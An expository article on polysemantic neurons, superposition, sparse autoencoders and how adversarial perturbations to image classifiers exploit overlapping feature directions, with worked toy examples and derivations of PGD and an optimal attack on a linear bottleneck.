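# Polysemantic neurons and the overlap of clean and adversarial activation pathways

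## Neurons, features, attacks and activation pathways

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons complicate the study of adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that cause a network to make mistakes. To find out what an attack does inside a network, researchers compare the neurons that a clean input activates with those that the attacked input activates. If many neurons respond to more than one concept, the two sets can overlap heavily even when the network represents quite different content.

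### Neurons and feature directions

A network passes its input through a series of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. The result is the neuron's activation for the network's input. The most common function, ReLU, leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

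In image networks, researchers count a channel as one neuron, where a channel is the grid of activations produced by sliding the same weights over the whole picture. To get a single number per image, they can take the largest value in the grid. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a tool for viewing how attacks act inside a network, did this for InceptionV1, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

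The activations of one layer form a vector $h$ with one entry per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as fur or French text. Sometimes a feature has a neuron to itself. More generally it corresponds to a pattern of activity across the whole layer, its feature direction, and the layer's activity on an input $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the sum in a form equivalent to this:

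$$h(x) \approx a_1(x)\,v_1 + a_2(x)\,v_2 + \dots + a_M(x)\,v_M$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $a_j(x)$ is how strongly the feature is present in $x$. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks work this way. One testable consequence is that if two inputs differ mainly in feature $j$, their activity vectors should differ by roughly a multiple of $v_j$. Stevinson and colleagues point to earlier experiments that found directions for languages, board-game states and places. Pushing the activity along such directions changed what the models did, which is better evidence than a correlation. Linear representation is still a hypothesis, though, and nobody has the full list of features for any large network.

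In a made-up layer of three neurons, the direction for "cat face" is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the direction for "car front" is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A photograph that shows a cat face with strength 2 gives the activity (1.6, 1.2, 0), and one that shows a car front with strength 2 gives (1.6, 0, 1.2). Neuron 1 has an activation of 1.6 both times, so nobody can tell the cat from the car by that neuron alone, although they are easy to tell apart from the activity of the whole layer.

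Neuron 1 is polysemantic, and real networks contain neurons like it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit of InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether the neuron detects some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, Olah and colleagues used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no common element. AISafety.info, an introductory site, gives the example of "sleekness": a neuron that detected it should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but researchers who tested neurons of the cat-and-car kind found that they responded only to cats and cars.

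A neuron can respond to things that look different without being polysemantic. InceptionV1 also has a unit that responds to dog heads whichever way they face, and Olah and colleagues count that as one concept with several cases. Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on a judgement about what is "unrelated", and some reported cases are less clear than 4e:55. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a neuron that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots, but both are foods, so the ferret test would be useful here too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer case in a small language model, a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

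The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, though the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes. Whatever its cause, polysemanticity also makes the connections between neurons hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between concepts, which no one can study separately by looking at the weight.

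### Sparse autoencoders

If one knew the feature directions, the sum above would reveal what a mixed neuron carries on a given input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to learn them from a large sample of the first network's activity. Its encoder turns an activity vector $h$ into a longer vector $z$, the sparse code, in which nearly all entries are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activity from the code:

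$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$$

The vectors $d_j$, which are the columns of the decoder's weight matrix, are the SAE features, and together they make up the dictionary. The second line has the same shape as the sum for $h(x)$, apart from the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$. In the standard version, training minimises the loss

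$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in the code, so every active entry increases the loss, and a larger $\lambda$ favors a sparser code over a more accurate reconstruction. The penalty is essential because a dictionary with more directions than the layer has neurons can generally reconstruct the same activity in infinitely many ways, and only the penalty narrows the choice.

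Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activity vectors from a layer of 512 neurons and studied a dictionary of 4,096 features most closely. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an image-model SAE that turns the 768 numbers for one image patch into a code of 8,192 numbers.

L0 is the number of SAE features active on an input, and researchers usually report its average. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for a small Qwen3 language model, with an L0 of 80 or 160, so at most about one feature in a hundred was active at a time. Their loss penalises L0 itself instead of the sum of activation sizes. This is closer to the goal of having few active features, but a count changes in jumps and gives no usable gradient,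 so they had to use an approximation in training.

The choice of L0 strongly affects which directions an SAE learns. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, it learned directions that blended features which tend to occur together, and these wrong directions gave a smaller reconstruction error than the true ones at the same L0 (2.73 against 4.88). Too high an L0 also mixed features, though many of the directions were still correct. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity well using directions that don't match the true features. The aircraft SAE accounts for 99.78% of the variance in activity it had not trained on, which shows that its code loses little, but not that each entry of the code matches something the image model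 uses. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the features, which they may not match.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs split some polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, the network that contains 4e:55, into parts with a more uniform meaning. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that process each position in the text separately) give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs. A sparse description can still use neurons with several meanings, but the result weakens the case for abandoning neurons altogether.

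### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Let $f$ be a classifier and $x$ an input. An adversarial example is an altered input $x' = x + \delta$ that meets two conditions:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x') \neq f(x)$$

This is the untargeted form. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and needs $f(x') = t$. The number $\varepsilon$ is the attack strength, and $p$ determines how the size of the change is measured. The limit applies to each pixel separately when $p = \infty$ and to the Euclidean length of the whole change when $p = 2$. An adversarial example must also keep its true class, so a person should still see a panda. The formula does not include this requirement and uses the size limit as a substitute, which works as long as $\varepsilon$ is small.

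Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to find such inputs. It needs a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the true class $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows, pixel by pixel, whether brightening or darkening would make the loss rise. With a limit on each pixel, one step of PGD is

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

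Each step moves every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls any pixel that is more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value back to that limit (this is the projection, $\Pi$). A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for the class $t$. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, take 50 steps of size $\varepsilon/4$ and restart five times. A pixel that keeps moving in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps, and the remaining steps adjust the others.

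An older method, FGSM, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) argued for taking many steps, as PGD does. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they allowed that isolated inputs with higher loss may exist. This evidence is a large part of why PGD became the default attack.

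They also turned the attack into a defence, adversarial training, which searches for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low on the worst input the attacker can find:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

PGD handles the inner maximum and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. The product is a robust model.

Nothing in the PGD update refers to any particular neuron. The attacker changes pixels so as to change the output, and whatever happens in between is a by-product. One can nevertheless describe it by subtracting the sum for the clean input from the sum for the attacked one:

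$$h(x') - h(x) \approx \sum_j \left(a_j(x') - a_j(x)\right) v_j$$

We can then describe an attack as a list of features that became stronger or weaker. We would like to have this list, but we can directly measure only the left-hand side, neuron by neuron.

### Activation pathways and their overlap

Das and colleagues define an activation pathway as the neurons that an input strongly activates or changes, together with the connections among them. In practice they keep only the top few neurons in each layer and score each connection by how much signal passes along it.

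Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, instead define the pathway as the smallest set of neurons that keeps the network's prediction unchanged. Their reason comes from the 2018 paper of the same title, which they were extending, where some of the most active neurons for a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog were not critical to recognising it. Because several neurons can do similar jobs, the choice of a smallest set is partly random. Cao and colleagues therefore steer the search towards sets in which the clean and the attacked image share channels, which produces some of the overlap they find.

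Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025) give a stricter definition in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*. In the special networks they study, every neuron has a gate that is (almost) fully on or off. A path runs from one input pixel to the output through one neuron per layer, and it is active only if every gate along it is on. The overlap between two inputs is a sum over the paths that are active for both, with each path weighted by the two inputs' values at its starting pixel.

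All these definitions pick out neurons or chains of neurons. None of them records which feature a neuron is carrying, and in the three-neuron layer from earlier that omission does real damage. Suppose an attack on the cat photograph succeeds completely, so that the layer now represents a car front and no cat face:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat photograph | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 |
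| Attacked cat photograph | 1.6 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Change | 0 | −1.2 | +1.2 |

A map of active neurons includes neuron 1 in both pathways, as if it played the same role in each. A map of changed neurons omits it, but if a later layer reads the car front by projecting the activity onto that direction, the result is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.2 = 2, of which neuron 1 contributes 1.28.

Das and colleagues made this the first design goal of Bluff, under the heading "Untangling activation pathways". They write that clean and attacked pathways can overlap significantly because some neurons are polysemantic, and they set out to find the neurons that respond differently to clean and attacked images. In the table, that approach finds neurons 2 and 3 but misses neuron 1.

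Polysemantic neurons are only one source of overlap between clean and adversarial pathways. An attacked cat photograph is nearly identical to the original, pixel for pixel, so the early layers respond to both in much the same way. The true class and the attacker's chosen class may also share features, as two species of snake do. A raw count of shared neurons includes overlap from all these sources, so determining how much is due to polysemantic neurons requires further evidence.

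Cao and colleagues consulted two experts from the team that won the attack competitions at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, about what they wanted from a pathway map. One wanted to know whether the clean and attacked pathways diverge at particular points or gradually, layer by layer. The other also wanted to compare the attacked image with clean images of the wrong class, to see where the network's response to an attacked panda image starts to resemble its response to a monkey, and then to trace the change back to the earlier neurons that caused it. Das and colleagues measure what the attack changes by subtracting each neuron's typical activation on clean images from its typical activation on attacked ones. A positive difference means that the attack excites the neuron, and a negative one that it inhibits it.

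Das and colleagues suggest defending against an attack by "blocking the alternative routes" that it opens up, and they planned to let users of Bluff delete a neuron and see how the prediction changes. But deleting a polysemantic neuron can also weaken features that the defence should preserve. Deleting neuron 1 cuts the car-front signal on the attacked photograph from 2 to 0.72, and it cuts the cat-face signal on the clean photograph by exactly as much. To remove the car front and spare the cat, a defence would have to act on the feature direction instead of the neuron.

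## Theory: why one neuron responds to unrelated concepts

Whether a defence can find a feature direction and act on it depends on how the neuron became mixed. There are three main theoretical explanations. In superposition, the network has more features than dimensions, so some feature directions have to overlap. Under rotation, the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. In incidental polysemanticity, two features come to share a neuron by chance during training, even though there are enough neurons to represent them separately.

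Introductory accounts often give only the first explanation, that a model has a limited number of neurons. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) is one example. But a list of the things a neuron responds to can't show which explanation is right. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a list doesn't show how many features the layer holds or the angles between their directions.

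### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks so small and artificial that they knew all the features in advance. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each the strength of one feature. A matrix $W$ squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, with $m$ smaller than $n$. The same matrix, transposed, then tries to restore the list:

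$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. Written out for a single feature, the formula is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\lVert W_i \rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is the interference, the false signal that other active features add because their directions overlap with $W_i$. If all the directions are perpendicular, the interference is zero, but then at most $m$ features can have a direction.

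Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each feature is absent (zero) with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random strength between 0 and 1.

In one experiment, the model had five dimensions to represent 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When every feature was always present, the model gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra features in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A version without the ReLU kept only the five most important features at every level of sparsity.

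Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is present, while storing it in a shared dimension causes an error only when interference gets through. Sparsity matters because the ReLU can block most of this interference when just one feature is present. If only feature $j$ is active, output $i$ should be zero, but it receives $(W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i$. If $W_i$ and $W_j$ point partly away from each other, this is negative and the ReLU correctly turns it into zero. If they point slightly towards each other, a small negative $b_i$ can cancel the false signal, but it also weakens feature $i$ when that feature is present.

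Serious errors therefore occur only when two or more features are present at once. With 20 independent features that are each present 1% of the time, about 18% of inputs contain at least one feature and fewer than 2% contain two or more. If each feature is present half the time, nearly every input contains two or more. The linear version cannot block interference even from a single feature, so it never benefits from storing extra features.

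Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the main results. The Redwood group found that the amount of sharing changed considerably with the activation function, so the exact sparsity at which sharing begins may not carry over to other models.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case by hand. Two independent features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, are each 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. The layer has one dimension and stores them in opposite directions, $h = f_1 - f_2$. The decoder reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$:

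| $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Probability | $h$ | Decoder's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $(1-p)^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0 | $p(1-p)$ | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | $p(1-p)$ | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | $p^2$ | 0 | 0, 0 |

Only the last row is wrong. The average squared error for each feature is therefore $p^2$, while the feature's variance is $p(1-p)$, and the share of variance that the decoder explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

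This is 0.89 when each feature is present 10% of the time and 0.99 when each is present 1% of the time, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder can scale and shift $h$ but can't clip it. Since $f_1$ and $f_2$ contribute equally to the variance of $h$, the squared correlation between $h$ and either feature is exactly 1/2, so half of each feature's variance stays unexplained however rare the features are. The best linear estimate of $f_1$ is $p + h/2$, which gives roughly 0.5 when only $f_1$ is present and roughly −0.5 when only $f_2$ is. Shi and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from a poor linear readout that a layer does not contain a feature.

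The alternative is to store $f_1$ perfectly and always output 0 for $f_2$, which gives a total error of $p$, compared with $2p^2$ for sharing. At $p = 0.01$, these errors are 0.01 and 0.0002. Sharing has the lower error whenever $p$ is below 1/2, or below 1/3 if the decoder outputs the average value of $f_2$ instead of 0.

Elhage and colleagues trained models of this size with features of varying strength and found sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share a dimension, and giving it its own dimension. Tom McGrath of DeepMind then exactly solved a version without the constant $b$ and found a fourth outcome. If both features are common and important, the model can store them in the *same* direction, with weights near 0.71, and so confuse them.

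### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold three at 120° to each other. Each pair has an inner product of −1/2, so if only one feature is active, the ReLU removes the interference and recovers the feature exactly. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer's activity is zero, just as it is when none is active, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

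High-dimensional spaces have much more room for nearly orthogonal directions. If two directions in $m$ dimensions have entries of $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$, with signs chosen at random, their inner product is a sum of $m$ terms, each $+1/m$ or $-1/m$. These terms mostly cancel, so the inner product typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{m}$, which is 0.1 in a hundred dimensions and 0.01 in ten thousand.

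A large overlap would take an unlikely run of matching signs. A standard inequality puts the probability of an overlap above $\varepsilon$ (here a tolerance for overlap, not an attack strength) at no more than $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $N$ directions form about $N^2/2$ pairs, some choice of directions keeps every pair within the tolerance as long as

$$N < e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$$

With a tolerance of 0.2, this guarantees room for about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, and for more than 480 million in 2,000.

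A layer may not be able to use that many features, because the small overlaps add up when several features are active. The number active at once, $k$, therefore matters more than the total. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear readout that works for every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows nearly as fast as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activity needs a width roughly proportional to $k$. If each feature is present with a fixed probability, $k$ grows with the number of features. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the number of features in their toy model is limited to an amount proportional to the layer's width times a factor that rises as features become rarer. This limit is well above one feature per dimension but far below exponential growth with width.

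### From shared dimensions to mixed neurons

The basic toy model has no neurons in the usual sense. Multiplying $W$ by any rotation $O$ leaves the output unchanged, because $(OW)^T(OW) = W^T W$, so the individual entries of $h$ have no special meaning. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. The second ReLU acts on each entry of $h$ separately, which favors aligning features with individual entries.

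In a model with ten features and five neurons, features that occurred often each had their own neuron. Once the features were sparse enough, some neurons represented several, while others in the same model often still represented only one. The same thing happened when a hidden layer of 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which would take 200 neurons without sharing.

Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron appears to respond to only one feature unless its weaker activations are also examined. Researchers have often seen this pattern in language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) presents a method that uses the range of a neuron's activation to separate its concepts.

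Which features overlap depends partly on how often they occur together. In the toy models, features that never occur together tended to interfere with each other, while features that usually occur together got perpendicular directions where there was room. Cat faces and car fronts rarely appear in the same photograph, so they could plausibly share a neuron. An attacker, however, can target combinations of features that rarely occur naturally, and attacks on toy networks exploit the overlaps directly.

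### Rotated axes

Suppose a layer of two neurons represents "cat face" as (1, 0) and "car front" as (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron then responds to both features and is polysemantic by any test that looks at one neuron at a time. But the directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating back recovers the original layer exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the angles between feature directions, which rotation doesn't change.

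In the three-neuron layer from the previous section, by contrast, the directions (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6) have an inner product of 0.64, so no rotation will make them perpendicular. A different linear readout can still separate the two features by dividing neuron 2's activation by 0.6 to get the cat and neuron 3's by 0.6 to get the car. This works only if there are no more features than neurons.

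Shi and colleagues show that when $n$ uncorrelated features of equal variance are represented in $m$ dimensions, even the best linear readout has a total error of at least $n - m$ times the variance of one feature. The one-dimension example meets this limit exactly, since its two features each lose half their variance, for a total error equal to the variance of one feature.

Rotation is a natural explanation for mixed neurons where no operation acts on each activation separately, as in a language model's residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. It is much less plausible in a layer that ends in a ReLU, because activations there can't be negative. If each feature sometimes appears alone, its direction therefore has no negative entries, and two such directions can be perpendicular only if no neuron has a nonzero entry in both. The rotated pair above doesn't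 qualify, since a ReLU would clip its −0.71 to zero.

The argument doesn't cover the many newer language models whose neurons can have negative activations, but other evidence does. If the axes were randomly rotated, each feature would be spread over most of the layer's neurons, which conflicts with the sparse neuron descriptions that Arora and colleagues found.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds two possibilities that do not fit the picture of one direction per feature. A network may represent a feature non-linearly, or it may build a representation by composition without separate features.

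### Chance collisions in training

*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) shows that mixed neurons can arise even when every feature could have its own neuron. The post *Incidental polysemanticity* details this for a toy model like the one above, but with at least as many neurons as features ($m \ge n$). Each training example contains exactly one feature, and training penalizes the sum of the hidden activations' absolute values.

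Training starts from random weights, so each feature is at first spread thinly over all the neurons. The reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks all of them by the same fixed amount. Weights above a certain threshold therefore grow and the rest shrink. With $\lambda$ as the strength of the penalty, the threshold for feature $i$ is

$$\theta = \frac{\lambda}{1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2}$$

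As the feature's total weight approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more neurons, until only one represents the feature. This is usually the neuron that happened to start with the largest weight.

Two given features have the same largest neuron with probability $1/m$. If their weights on it have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the ReLU at the output blocks the interference, and nothing in training separates the two. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is

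$$\frac{n^2}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{2m} = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons matched this formula well. It predicts about 64 mixed neurons when there are 256 neurons and four when there are 4,096 (sixteen neurons per feature).

A shared neuron of this kind looks like the shared dimension in the two-feature example, with one feature on the positive side and the other on the negative, but here other neurons are unused. The result depends on the setup. One commenter on the post predicted that far fewer neurons would stay mixed if features sometimes occurred together in training, because sharing would then cause errors. The reply was that unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, though nobody had measured the effect. The setup also uses an activation penalty, which is uncommon in ordinary training, although Lecomte and colleagues also obtained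 collisions from noise in the neurons.

### What each cause implies for a cure

| Cause | Angles between feature directions | Effect of rotating the axes | Effect of adding neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Some differ from 90°, because there are too few dimensions | None of the overlap goes away | Can end the overlap once every feature has its own dimension |
| Rotation | All 90° | Separates the features completely | Unnecessary |
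| Incidental polysemanticity | 180° for a colliding pair in the toy model | None of the overlap goes away | Slow: mixed neurons fall in proportion to $1/m$ |

For 256 features, the expected number of incidental collisions drops below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests a repair that needs fewer neurons, though only as an idea. One would copy the mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and train a bit longer, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. Changing the training instead of the layer's size also has some support. In a comment on the work of Elhage and colleagues, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer report a way of initialising and training toy models with many neurons that leaves no mixed neurons, in some cases with no apparent loss of accuracy.

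Superposition is harder to remove because it lowers the model's loss. Elhage and colleagues eliminated it from their toy models by penalising hidden activations, but the loss rose because the models dropped their less important features. The same penalty drives the competition between neurons that produces incidental collisions, so it may remove superposition without removing those collisions. SAEs instead leave the network unchanged and try to estimate the overlapping directions afterwards.

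Nobody knows which cause is most common in large networks, or whether one can tell from a finished network without having watched it train.

### One missed concept, or several?

All of this assumes that no single concept explains all of the neuron's responses. For neurons that respond to both cats and cars, for example, researchers ruled out "sleekness" as the shared concept. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces discussion of this concern back to a 2016 paper on "multifaceted" neurons, which respond to many types of feature that may or may not be related.

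Some ways of counting polysemantic neurons hardly test whether a neuron responds to unrelated concepts. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the most active 30% for more than one class of text. On the film-review dataset IMDB, more than 60% of the most active neurons in GPT-2 were shared between the two classes. But the classes are positive and negative reviews, so a neuron that detects talk about films would be among the most active for both.

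A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may be detecting one thing that observers may miss, the word "bank". *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tests this explanation with a two-by-two design that separates shared word form from shared meaning. In models from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, shared words distorted the usual measures of superposition. But they can't explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, which have no words in common.

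Cammarata, one of the researchers who first described the cat-and-car neuron, has made the broadest version of the objection. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that the field misread its best-known examples. On this view, most apparent mixtures come from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's concept spreads step by step to related ones until the last no longer resembles the first. For example, a neuron for the letters "iy" might extend to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

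Cammarata's main experimental evidence concerns the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons were easy to interpret. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons were the whole explanation, the improved network's neurons should have been just as hard to interpret. But Cammarata also writes that the old architecture made the later layers "overflow", which sounds much like a shortage of room in those layers.

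Examining what a neuron adds to the model's output, as well as what activates it, can also reveal a missed concept. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and John the evangelist. The neuron adds the name "John" in both cases, which connects two uses that otherwise look unrelated. In the cases the paper sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

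That is good evidence against the idea that most neurons write jumbled outputs. It is weaker evidence about neurons that use their two signs for different things, like the shared dimension in the two-feature example, because these neurons add only one concept at a time. Another figure from Cammarata's essay, that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, has the same limitation. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with cats on the positive side and cars on the negative would count as two clean poles.

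Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also test short descriptions of neurons by whether they predict when the neurons fire. They report that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable in this sense. According to the summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), most neurons had a single grouping of contexts and reasons for firing.

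The sparsity result is weaker evidence, because sparse activity is also the condition that makes superposition useful. In a Qwen model, keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active blocks raised the loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token (a word or piece of a word) but a larger number of them. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number rose about twentyfold.

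## Toy networks: how an attack exploits overlapping features

Superposition relies on sparse features rarely occurring together, but an attacker can choose inputs in which many occur at once. In a toy network with known feature directions, researchers can calculate the most damaging change to an input and compare it with the changes PGD finds.

### Interference on clean and attacked inputs

Suppose a layer's activity is a sum of feature directions of length 1, $h = a_1v_1 + \dots + a_Mv_M$, and a later layer reads feature $j$ by projecting the activity onto $v_j$. Since $v_j \cdot v_j = 1$, the readout is the feature's own activation plus the interference:

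$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

On a clean input nearly all the $a_i$ are zero, so the interference has few terms, and those few tend to have mixed signs.

Suppose a layer of 20 dimensions represents 100 features, and feature $j$ overlaps with each of the other 99 by either 0.2 or −0.2. If $j$ is absent and five others are present with strength 0.5, each of the five adds 0.1 or −0.1 to the readout of $j$. These contributions partly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.2. A bias of −0.3 before the ReLU would usually remove it.

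An attacker could change each of the other 99 features by only 0.05, upwards where the overlap is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change would add 0.01 to the readout, and together they would add 0.99, enough to make feature $j$ look fully present. The whole change has a Euclidean length of about 0.5. Increasing feature $j$ alone by that amount would raise the readout by only 0.5, and random changes of the same length would typically move it by about 0.1. A network can therefore be robust to random noise and still fail on a deliberately chosen change of the same size.

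Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, compare this with compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Its guarantees hold with high probability for random inputs, but not for inputs an adversary picks. They also argue that the damage can build up from layer to layer, because the false features in one layer become inputs to the next, where the attacker can exploit overlaps again. Their toy networks don't test this because they have only one narrow layer.

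Elhage and colleagues had described the same weakness by listing the weights that connect each input feature to the first feature's readout. Without superposition, the list is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, it is something like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and each ε lets an attacker change the readout by perturbing a different feature. More training data may not remove the weakness, since sharing dimensions between features can be the best solution for sparse data even when the data are unlimited.

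### The best attack on a linear bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues worked out the attacker's best choice for a small classifier. Its input is a list of numbers divided into $C$ blocks, one for each class, and each number is a piece of evidence for its class. Most of the numbers are zero and the rest lie between 0 and 1. The true class is the one whose evidence has the largest sum. The network squeezes the input into $m$ numbers and then computes a score for each class:

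$$h = W_e\,x, \qquad z = W_d\,h$$

Because $m$ is smaller than $C$, the class directions have to overlap. The network can still classify inputs correctly because the right class only needs the highest score. The trained networks were more than 95% accurate.

With photographs, researchers rely on the attack's size limit to keep the true class unchanged. In the toy setting, they can check this by adding up the evidence again after the attack.

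Let $j$ be the true class, $k$ the class the attacker wants, and $w_c$ the row of $W_d$ that gives the score of class $c$. The attacker wants to raise the margin $z_k - z_j = (w_k - w_j) \cdot h$. A change $\delta$ to the input changes $h$ by $W_e\delta$, and so changes the margin by

$$(w_k - w_j)^T W_e\,\delta = g^T\delta, \qquad \text{where } g = W_e^T(w_k - w_j)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. If the attack can have a length of at most $\varepsilon$, then

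$$g^T\delta \le \lVert g \rVert\,\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert$$

The margin rises by the full $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$ only when $\delta$ points along $g$ and uses the whole budget. The best attack is therefore

$$\delta \propto W_e^T(w_k - w_j)$$

It lifts class $k$ above class $j$ whenever the original lead of class $j$ is smaller than $\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert$.

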